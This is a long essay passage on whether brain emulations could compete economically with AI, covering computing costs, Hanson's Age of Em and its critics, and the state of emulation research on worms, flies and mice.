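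The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on its model of the neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich designed a simpler model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns with 13 operations. Using it would reduce the computation for neurons by a factor of nearly a hundred, but modellers do not know whether it would preserve a person's skills and character.

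In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Even the bottom of that range is 18 times too high for an emulation to compete in the worked example. Of the estimates mentioned here, only the lower part of Merkle's range is low enough.

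Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the computing needs of two specific designs. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five connected compartments that follow Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and its synapses, the junctions between neurons, become weaker or stronger for a short time after use. They conclude that emulating a human brain would take a very large cluster, but that systems like xAI's Colossus could handle it. Colossus's 100,000 chips could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, and one percent of that capacity would match the highest computing requirement in the table.

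Neither design includes long-term changes in the synapses, so neither could form new memories. An accountant emulated this way could not learn a new tax code, or remember in the afternoon what a client had said that morning. The designs also omit glial cells and the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. A useful worker would probably need at least some of these features, and including them would increase *E*.

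Better software could greatly reduce *E*. Sandberg quotes a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that assumes 10^15 synapses, each receiving about one signal per second. Simulations usually update every synapse every tenth of a millisecond, which would mean 10^19 updates per second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, so it would need about 10^15. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that event-driven methods could save several orders of magnitude, although Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because they change continuously. On Meier's figures, reaching 10^13 would also require skipping or combining about 99 percent of the signals, and it is unclear whether the result would still behave like the person.

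Counts of operations may also make emulations look cheaper than they are. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processing speed does. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and link capacity 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed grows about 240-fold in ten years and link capacity only about fivefold. AI systems face the same problem, but engineers have put much more work into running AI across many chips.

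Sandberg sees no reason why an AI built from scratch should need as much computing power as a brain. A computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because human thought uses slow and redundant representations. This supports Tyler's view of running costs, at least for tasks that suit computers. Sandberg adds that other systems might do the same mental work much more or much less efficiently than brains.

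These estimates also imply a limit on how many emulations could run. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. That capacity could run a billion emulations if each needed 10^13 operations per second, but only ten thousand if each needed 10^18. Even if buyers would pay for expensive emulations, ten thousand of them would earn a negligible share of world income unless each was extraordinarily well paid.

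### Work that machines cannot do, or that buyers will not give them

An emulation would not have to compete with AI for jobs that no AI can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adapts Restrepo's model to a world in which physical tasks take far more computing than cognitive ones, based on Moravec's observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. If automating physical work is expensive enough, people could keep doing it for a very long time. Emulations might also do well at physical work, because they would inherit the brain's skill at controlling a body. But they would need robots as capable as the bodies biological workers already have. And once an emulated plumber could operate such a robot, plumbing could be automated.

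Even when an AI can do a job, it may cost too much to use. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision systems can already do. By that analysis, employing people will still make financial sense for decades, even if automation costs halve every year. An emulation could take such work only if it cost less than both the AI and the person who does the job now.

Workers can earn high wages until machines take over their jobs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can rise in the early stages of automation and then fall steeply. Restrepo similarly finds that people may earn a premium for a skill until an algorithm can replace it. Biological workers would benefit from the scarcity of such skills, but emulations would soon end it by copying themselves, as in Hanson's example of the lawyer. The emulations' combined earnings could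 still be large.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion that people will not be missed. It argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of human verification, and that people will still have to decide what machines should do and accept liability for the results. An emulation with a good lawyer's judgement could check an AI's contracts, but it could hardly accept liability if it was somebody's property, as Tyler expected. It would also have to compete for this work with billions of biological people, who need no computing power to think.

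Some customers may insist on a human. Restrepo treats this preference as adding to the computing power AI needs, since a sufficiently capable AI might make up for its lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better diagnosis because a machine made it. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. If buyers wanted a human mind, an emulated counsellor might qualify, but a runner with a simulated body might not. Popular emulations might also lose some appeal once anyone could hire another copy.

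Special hardware could give emulations a lower price per operation than AI. Intel's Hala Point, built for event-driven simulation, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. By Sandberg's round figures of 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, it would take about 87 such systems to match a human brain's neurons and more than 6,000 to match its synapses. Sandberg thinks special hardware can save one or two orders of magnitude, which might close an 18-fold gap but not an 18,000-fold one. AI companies can order special chips too, and they would spread the design costs over a larger market.

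### Teams of different people

The break-even condition compares one emulation with one AI, but most people work in organisations. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows why this could matter. Its main example has fourteen workers: six coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers with the opposite scores, and two people who are poor at both but good at coordinating others. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores for coding and writing, so a weakness in either skill holds it back. A lone coder and a firm of six coders both have a competence of 1.8. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

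Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". They then introduce an AI with the average competence of people working alone, about 1.7, and their average ability to coordinate. All its copies have the same weaknesses, so employing more of them does not fill the gaps. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of the AI. Imas and colleagues chose the assumptions behind these numbers to make the mechanism clear, and do not present the numbers as forecasts.

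Emulations could keep this advantage without many volunteers. The gain comes from combining coders with writers, so copies of one coder and one writer would form equally good teams. Real jobs require many more than two skills, but Hanson thought in 1994 that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He also expected copies to do worse in trades that depend on creativity, because they would think too much alike. It is hard to choose in advance a few dozen people with all the different ideas an organisation might need.

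The coders and writers in the example earn 2.90 because there are only twelve of them. Emulated specialists would not keep such high wages, because they would be copied until their pay fell to their running costs. An emulated specialist could still break even while using nearly three times as much computing as a copy of the AI, since its work is worth nearly three times as much in a mixed team. The emulation in the worked example uses 18 times as much computing as the AI, so it would not break even.

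That allowance disappears as the AI improves. Once it is better than every person at both coding and writing, the specialists' pay falls to 0.39 and the coordinators' to 0.48. Biological workers still accept these wages because their time is worth only 0.25 to them outside the firm. At that pay, an emulation would have to run on less than half the computing power of an AI copy. Imas and colleagues also prove that if the AI surpasses every possible mixture of people in every ability and costs no more than they do, firms employ only machines.

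AI developers could also build models that differ in useful ways. The example includes only one kind of AI, but a company could combine a model that is good at coding with one that is good at writing. Emulations would then have an advantage only if people differed in more useful ways than the available models did.

AIs may eventually work together better than humans do. Human firms become less efficient as they grow, because people have limited attention, pass on incomplete information and pursue their own careers. Copies of an AI could share their complete working state, and in the model a sufficiently cooperative AI forms giant firms whose costs fall as they grow. Present systems are far from this. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, partly because agents lost context or worked at cross-purposes. Copies of one person might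 trust each other more than strangers do, but they would still have to explain their work to each other in words.

### Living on capital

An emulation that cannot earn its running costs can still live on what it owns. The fall in computing prices that leaves it uncompetitive as a worker also reduces the capital it needs. At $2 per subjective hour, a year of continuous life at human speed costs about $17,500, which would require about $350,000 in capital at a 5 percent return. If computing became ten times cheaper, the emulation would need only $35,000. At $2,000 per hour, it would need about $350 million.

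In 1994, Hanson advised people to prepare for either uploads or AI by spreading their savings across many kinds of assets. He thought ordinary people with shares in the firms that financed uploads could stop working and still grow richer. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing, so shares in computing would be the most valuable asset an emulation could bring with it. Restrepo suggests supporting people who own little through universal payments or by treating computing as a public resource. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* similarly proposes giving workers a small part of the rapidly growing output.

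Emulations would complicate such payments. If every copy received the same income, an emulation could collect more by copying itself, and the scheme would pay for a growing population that did no work. If each original person received one payment, a million copies might have to share it. Hanson saw a related problem with his own proposal to tax uploads and compensate the people whose wages they reduced. If each copy counted as a person, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

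## Selecting and copying people instead of altering them

Hanson expects nearly all emulations to descend from a very small number of people, so how a government counts copies would matter a great deal in his scenario. That expectation is also the main reply to Tyler's claim that uploads need mind surgery. An employer who can copy minds has little reason to operate on a mediocre worker when it is easier to find somebody who already does the job superbly and copy that person a million times. Hanson works out the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016).

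### The workforce in *The Age of Em*

Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction* that most emulations will be copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs". In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he gives a lower figure of a few hundred. He ranks these people with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and expects them to be workaholics who love their jobs. If a trillion emulations came from a thousand people, each person would have a billion copies on average.

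Copying would also change the mix of jobs. Employers now hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers are expensive. In a passage from his book that Econlib quoted, Hanson points out that the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Copying also makes training cheap. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson calculates an emulation's wage by adding the cost of running it, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose a lawyer's training takes twenty subjective years of computing, day and night, at $2 an hour. That would cost about $350,000, or 35 cents per copy if a million copies shared it. Trainers could therefore afford to train a hundred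 copies in different ways, then put many copies of only the best one to work.

Hanson also expects copying to save most of the cost of rest. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one that works the same hours and then rests for sixteen. He calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects most emulations to be spurs at any given moment. In his chapter summaries, he estimates the saving at a factor of two or three and concedes that whatever a spur learns is lost. He thinks emulations would regard a spur's end as forgetting a few hours rather than as a death.

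In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that operators could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment at which it works best, and start every short task from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so, because people spend much of their time tired, distracted, bored or asleep. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn the background, and the operators would then save its state as a new starting point.

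Changing an emulation's speed also helps. A fast manager can supervise more people, and a team that has fallen behind can speed up until it catches the others. The cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, so a subjective hour costs the same at any speed. Speed also helps keep a worker's training from going out of date. Hanson expects a mind to become inflexible after a working life of perhaps a subjective century. At a thousand times human speed, a century passes in about five weeks, close to the month in which he expects the economy to double, so the job changes little before the worker retires.

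None of these steps edits anyone's character. Even when an emulation becomes depressed or lovesick, Hanson's remedy is to go back to a copy saved before the trouble began. He allows for about a thousand useful "tweaks" to the mind, but not for any wider redesign. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, takes the tweaks to include enhancements that at most double IQ. Workers enhanced this way would no longer be unaltered emulations, even if they kept their motives and character. But selection, copying and training would all work without such enhancements.

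### How much selection adds

If people's productivity in a job follows a bell curve, someone at the one-in-a-million mark is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. How much more that person produces depends on how much output each standard deviation represents, so the table shows results for two invented values. For pools of different sizes, it compares the least productive of the best thousand people in each pool with a typical person.

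| Size of the pool | Standard deviations above average | Output if each one adds 20 percent of the typical level | Output if each one multiplies it by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 million | 3.1 | 1.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 billion | 4.75 | 1.95 times | 6.9 times |
| 8 billion | 5.2 | 2.0 times | 8.1 times |

On the first assumption, an employer choosing from a million volunteers would get workers about four-fifths as productive as the best thousand people on Earth, provided the volunteers were representative of the world's population. A shortage of volunteers would therefore do little harm to the quality or size of the workforce.

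Choosing well is harder than the table implies. If a test of ability has a correlation of 0.5 with performance in the job, choosing people by the test yields only half the gain, in standard deviations, of choosing them by performance itself. Emulation helps because an employer can try out a copy in the job. But Hanson also expects the people in his scenario to need many virtues at once, including being smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm and gritty. If an employer picks one person in a million for the sum of two unrelated traits, that person will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above average in each. With ten unrelated traits the figure falls to 1.5, a level that about one person in fifteen reaches in any one trait. The search is easier if good qualities tend to occur together.

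### What a better worker still costs

Selection does not reduce the computing that an emulation needs, because a brilliant lawyer's brain has as many neurons to simulate as a dull one's. It does increase the work done in a subjective hour, and so the computing that an AI needs to match it. In the earlier example, the middle emulation used 18 times as much computing as the AI. Doubling its output through selection would cut the ratio to 9, and a 6.9-fold gain would cut it to 2.6, which is still too high to break even. For the emulation that used the most computing in that example, the same 6.9-fold gain would leave a ratio of about 2,600. Spurs do not improve these figures, because the example already left out the computing used during rest. Starting copies from the best moment of the day would help, but only by the difference in output between the best hour and an ordinary working hour.

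In some work, quantity cannot replace quality. A thousand average physicists may never have the idea that one exceptional physicist has. If no AI can have it either, an emulation of that physicist can charge far more than its running costs. This advantage lasts only while the best people outperform the best machines, and selection can reach the top of the human range only once. Suppose, as before, that machines' software becomes ten times as efficient every decade. Doubling emulations' output through selection would delay the point at which machines overtake them by three years, and a 6.9-fold gain would delay it by a little over eight.

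Three years would be enough for Hanson, who expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two in calendar time. He also assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In the io9 interview, which predates large language models, he bases his pessimism about AI on conversations with experienced researchers. They typically told him that their subfields had covered five to ten percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

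McCluskey also doubted whether emulations would have many subjective centuries before somebody built AI from scratch. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation does a thousand years of thinking in one calendar year, and some emulations would be AI researchers. If AI research depends mainly on thinking, a short era by the calendar gives emulations little protection from AI. It gives them more if research has to wait for experiments and new computers, or if Hanson is right that intelligence consists of a vast store of separate tricks.

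### Able workers or docile ones

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague and critic of Hanson's, expected buyers to choose "robot-like humans", by which he meant "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. He asked why employers would pick anyone else if they could choose from the whole of humanity. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he inferred that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI, and that it was silly to discuss their love lives or religion, as Hanson does at length.

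Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that obedience and working hours have varied greatly in the past without making people unrecognisable. For example, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. He thought the few hundred most productive people alive today were the best guide to emulations. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he added that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like, and that none of the dozens of articles he had read on what makes workers productive favoured robot-like ones.

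Caplan had estimated that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan took 23 statements from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80 percent. Hanson set aside four of the statements as misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's view that emulations would have no personality in the human sense. Without those, Hanson put the figure at 31 percent. Neither economist had any emulations to observe, so the percentages measure only how far the two disagree.

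Caplan set out his fuller position in July 2016, arguing that most emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and that their makers would decide whom to copy. Owners could also learn exactly how much to demand by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, seeing how much they achieved, and then punishing any copy that did less. Past slave owners had to guess each slave's ability, and if they set quotas too high, they punished people who could not have met them. As an example of skilled work under terror, Caplan cited the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb.

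Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan reasonably objected that this evidence comes mostly from workers who can quit, but one weapons programme is not much evidence either. Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and found no support for Caplan's prediction, although Bradley Hansen complained in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson added that the first scans will destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This is a good argument about the first volunteers, but their expectations would not bind whoever owned the copies ten years later.

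Both economists disagree with Tyler about the need for surgery. Even Caplan thinks employers can get safe workers by choosing docile people. Selecting for docility means accepting less ability, though. If the two traits are unrelated and an employer gives them equal weight, the one-in-a-million worker is 3.4 standard deviations above average in ability instead of 4.75. If each standard deviation is worth 20 percent of typical output, the employer loses about 14 percent of the worker's output. Cheaper supervision might make up for this. Caplan similarly says in *Robin's Turing Test* that owners of docile slaves need not spend resources on frightening them. If docile people are also less inventive, as Hanson's examples suggest, the loss is larger.

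Selection also limits how robot-like the workers can be. Even the humblest workaholic has moods, attachments and opinions. No one available for scanning is like the emulations Caplan describes, which never disagree with each other and mind nothing except disappointing their masters. To get them, an employer would need many rounds of breeding or surgery, which selection was meant to avoid.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought emulations would be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", without sexual desire or any thought beyond the task at hand. Hanson, who quotes him in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replied that traits that look wasteful are often useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. He cited Alexander himself, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding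 job, as someone the market would want almost unchanged.

Hanson's reply is sound about crude changes, but his own scenario weakens some of the examples. For example, a rested copy that works for an hour and then ends has less need for a break. He also notes that workers who attend to office politics get ahead of those who only do their tasks, but office politics may help the worker without helping the firm. One of his readers added that a firm would have good reason to prefer an altered emulation that did the same work with ten percent less processing power. Because the altered version could take over a whole industry, its designers could earn a fortune by licensing it. Copying therefore increases the reward for a successful edit as much as it does for finding a good original.

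### Copies that accept deletion

Copying would also make useful edits easier to discover. Shulman describes how experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones that did best and delete the rest. They could use the same method to test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs, brain surgery or altered genes. He expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and experimenters could use those without knowing why they worked. Hanson's assumption that brains are too poorly understood to redesign therefore does less to rule out altered emulations than it appears to.

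This depends on emulations that do not resist deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its members would let operators replace them with a fresh copy after every task. Operators could also test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively, start any number of workers from it, and delete them before experience changed their values. Where wages barely cover computing costs, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid other emulations for hardware.

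Shulman thinks no one would have to engineer this willingness from nothing, because some people already care more about the survival of someone psychologically like them than about their own survival in a strict sense. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Employers could select for such attitudes along with skill.

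In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that contracts and property rights would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. This requires people who accept such a deal peacefully, but they need not be devoted to a group. He adds that workers who always return to one saved state lose what they learned in different jobs, and that nobody has an easy way to merge those lessons into a single mind. Hanson is persuasive about very large groups, since shared values have rarely held together anything as big as a nation. But his alternative also selects for an unusual attitude to death, and he concedes that some selection of this kind would occur.

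### A different population

Selection can change a population quickly without changing anybody in it. Suppose one kind of emulation makes up one percent of the total, and its numbers grow ten percent more each month than those of its rivals. Its share will be about nine percent after two years and about half after four. If this kind cares less about friendship than the others do, the population's average concern for friendship will fall as its share grows.

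Selecting people to copy can have much the same result as altering them. If an engineer raised an ordinary person's appetite for work from the average to the one-in-a-million level, most people would call it a major change of character. Employers could fill a city with equally driven workers just by choosing whom to scan, and each of those workers would remember a childhood and still be recognisable to old friends. The people selected would not have to be altered, but nearly everyone else would have no copies at work.

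A single round of selection cannot produce anything outside the human range, but repeated rounds might. If each generation of copies moved a trait by a tenth of a standard deviation, a hundred generations would move it by ten standard deviations. On a bell curve, the most extreme of eight billion people would be only a little over six standard deviations from the average. Learning alone probably could not change copies that much. Minds grow inflexible with experience, so employers would eventually have to return to a younger saved copy and lose the accumulated changes. Software edits do not have this limit, because operators could apply them to the younger copy too.

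Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warns, in Shulman's summary, that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. In the scenario Shulman describes, falling slightly behind means being unable to pay for a computer, so emulations must adopt any change that increases output, even one that risks insanity or alters their values. The result may be a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. Like Moravec's account of people who replace their minds piece by piece, this argument depends on competition never easing. It also depends on the valued traits costing more than they contribute, which Hanson denied in his reply to Alexander.

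Shulman suggests that people should choose, test and bring up the first emulations for benevolence, so that they can later restrain competition through some form of global coordination. Choosing for benevolence as well as ability would lower output by about 14 percent on the figures used above, the same as choosing for docility, but without the saving on supervision. If only one firm did this, it would lose its market to the others, so the plan depends on everyone having to do it.

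## Measurements of brain emulation research and forecasts of its arrival

Nobody can choose which people to copy, for their benevolence or any other reason, until someone knows how to copy a person. Tyler expected that knowledge to come long after machines could think. In 2008 he had little evidence beyond estimates of computing power, but neuroscientists have since made measurable progress. The most complete measurements are by Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed research on the worm *C. elegans*, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies, mice and humans.

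To emulate a brain, researchers have to record what neurons do in living brains, map how neurons connect in dead ones, and fit a computer model to both. The table shows roughly how far each kind of work had progressed by 2025. A few of its figures come from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, the physician who led the project.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recording of single neurons | Wiring map | Most complete model |
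|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | about half | about ten complete maps | basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | about 80 percent of the brain | images of the whole brain, tracing unfinished | some eye and swimming movements |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | tens of thousands | complete | whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | about a million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | patches of the cortex |
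| Human | 86 billion | small samples in patients | one cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

The human model is the furthest from an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though such scans are far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The work tested whether computers could handle a network of that size. The map of real human wiring is much smaller, with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104.

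Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only reproduces outward behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

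### Why a wiring map is not enough

*C. elegans* has had a published wiring map since 1986, and Schons notes that a computer chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Yet nobody has emulated the worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a three-page summary, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The wiring map does not provide most of the numerical values that a model of the worm's brain needs.

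An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little of their chemistry, such as which signalling molecules a neuron releases, which receptors its neighbours have, and which channels let electric current through its membrane. These details determine whether a signal excites or quiets the next cell, how strongly, and how soon that cell can fire again. Modellers can estimate some of this from the activity of living neurons, but observation alone is often not enough. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Experimenters can find out by switching one off with light, a technique called optogenetics. They would have to do this on a very large scale to work out how the neurons in a whole brain affect one another.

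No laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Recordings that cover half of a worm's neurons last only a few minutes and require the worm to be immobile. When the worm crawls freely, the share drops below a third, because its head swings too fast and its body bends in ways that tracking software cannot follow. In zebrafish, the usual method makes active neurons glow, but the camera typically takes one to 30 pictures a second, too slow to catch each time a neuron fires. Chemical signals are even harder to record, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that change how whole circuits behave.

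Schons reports that electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings per second, and that microscopes can now sample a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17 trillion readings per second, about 860,000 times the current microscope rate. Capacity has therefore grown about twelvefold per decade. If that rate continues, recording a whole human brain is roughly 55 years away. The project's summary gives a slower rate of fivefold per decade, which would mean 85 years. Both estimates may be optimistic, since light does not travel far through brain tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

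Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose that researchers collect complete recordings, wiring maps and molecular data from the same small animals, and use them to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers could then apply what they learned to a mammal's brain that they had scanned but never fully recorded. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has begun collecting such a dataset. It recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls predicting activity from structure speculative and says that surprisingly few people are working on it.

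Neuroscientists disagree about whether brain emulation can work. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What are memories made of?* About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. But most also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring individual biomolecules in at least some cases. Respondents then estimated the probability that someone could in theory use a perfectly preserved brain to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers had only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave, and 62 percent if they also had detailed recordings from the cells of that particular brain. For a human upload, researchers would have to make those recordings before the person died.

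Learning is a separate problem because a scan of dead tissue records each connection at a single moment and cannot show how that connection would have changed with experience. Researchers have to discover the rule for these changes from living tissue, which can be slow, since an experiment on how a memory settles over a week takes a week. If they get the rule slightly wrong, an emulation might behave like the original at first but diverge over the following months. An employer could hide the fault by restarting the emulation every day, but the emulation would lose everything it had learned.

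### What a map costs

Tracing a neuron in the first worm map cost about $16,500 at today's prices. Recent work on small animals costs about $100 per neuron, and the project's summary forecasts about $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1, which is close to the summary's $100 billion threshold for attempting it. The corresponding threshold for a mouse is $1 billion, or about $14 per neuron.

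But the figure of $100 comes from small animals, and mammals' neurons are much larger and more branched. Software traces each neuron through thousands of images, and people then correct its mistakes. According to Schons, this correction takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, at a cost of about $1,000. Correcting 70 million neurons at that rate would cost $70 billion. Google Research's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces the human work about 80-fold, which would lower the cost to $875 million.

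Schons is more optimistic. He describes a path to a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million, using two further advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own colour so software can follow it more easily. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, assuming software does nearly all the checking. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain by any of these methods. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028.

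To estimate the cost for humans, Schons multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. If scans stayed that expensive, creating Hanson's workforce of a thousand carefully chosen people would cost tens of trillions of dollars. A $20 billion scan adds only $20 per copy when spread over a billion copies, but $2 billion per copy when spread over ten. The price of a scan would therefore hardly matter in an economy with trillions of emulations, but it could prevent such an economy from getting started.

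Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to the direct goals of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work on neuroscience, hardware and software is included. Tyler predicted a field of hobbyists, which was about right for its size but less accurate about motives. Many of these researchers want to understand the brain or test treatments for its diseases, and they would still have those reasons if a cheaper artificial worker arrived.

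### The fruit fly in a simulated body

Researchers have come closest to combining brain mapping and modelling in the fruit fly. A wiring map of a female fly's brain was finished in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues also list a 2025 map by Berg and colleagues that covers a male's entire brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 another group published a map of a female's brain and nerve cord that also identifies which muscles and organs the neurons serve, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

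The neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model of roughly 140,000 simple threshold neurons. When they stimulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, much as it does in real flies. The model also reproduced the response that makes a fly groom its antennae. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was kept silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere.

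In March 2026, Eon Systems showed this brain model controlling a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up on them, then walks on and starts to eat. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory input from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

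Much of the movement comes from outside the brain model, which supplies a few signals, such as "turn" or "go forward". Separate controllers convert these signals into leg movements. Engineers had trained the controllers to imitate real flies, and they chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The interface uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The team added a model of vision but calls its effect on behaviour somewhat "decorative".

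Eon's fly cannot learn, and its makers write that it also largely lacks hormones and internal states, so it has no equivalent of being hungry or full. They warn against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The June map gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that sensory neurons in each part of the body have the most influence over that part's muscles, while the central brain exerts weaker control from a distance. Eon uses trained controllers in place of much of that local circuitry. The Transmitter reports that researchers have found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and worms.

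Whether this counts as an emulation depends on the definition. The website for Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) sets a minimum standard: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and activity on the timescale at which neurons fire. The fly model comes fairly close, but a model can meet this standard without being accurate or able to learn. (Shiu helped write the 2025 report and build Eon's fly, and he holds shares in the company, as disclosed on the website.) An emulated worker would need much more than the minimum. Even a perfect emulation of a fly would not show whether the same methods could capture what a lawyer learned in twenty years of practice.

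### Four forecasts

The oldest detailed forecast is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They listed levels of detail at which a brain model might work, from networks of simple neurons down to single molecules, and calculated when a million dollars would buy enough computing for each. For a model of the electrical activity in every part of every neuron, they got 2033 by extending the trend in supercomputers and 2068 by extending the trend in ordinary computers. They concluded that if this level of detail is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

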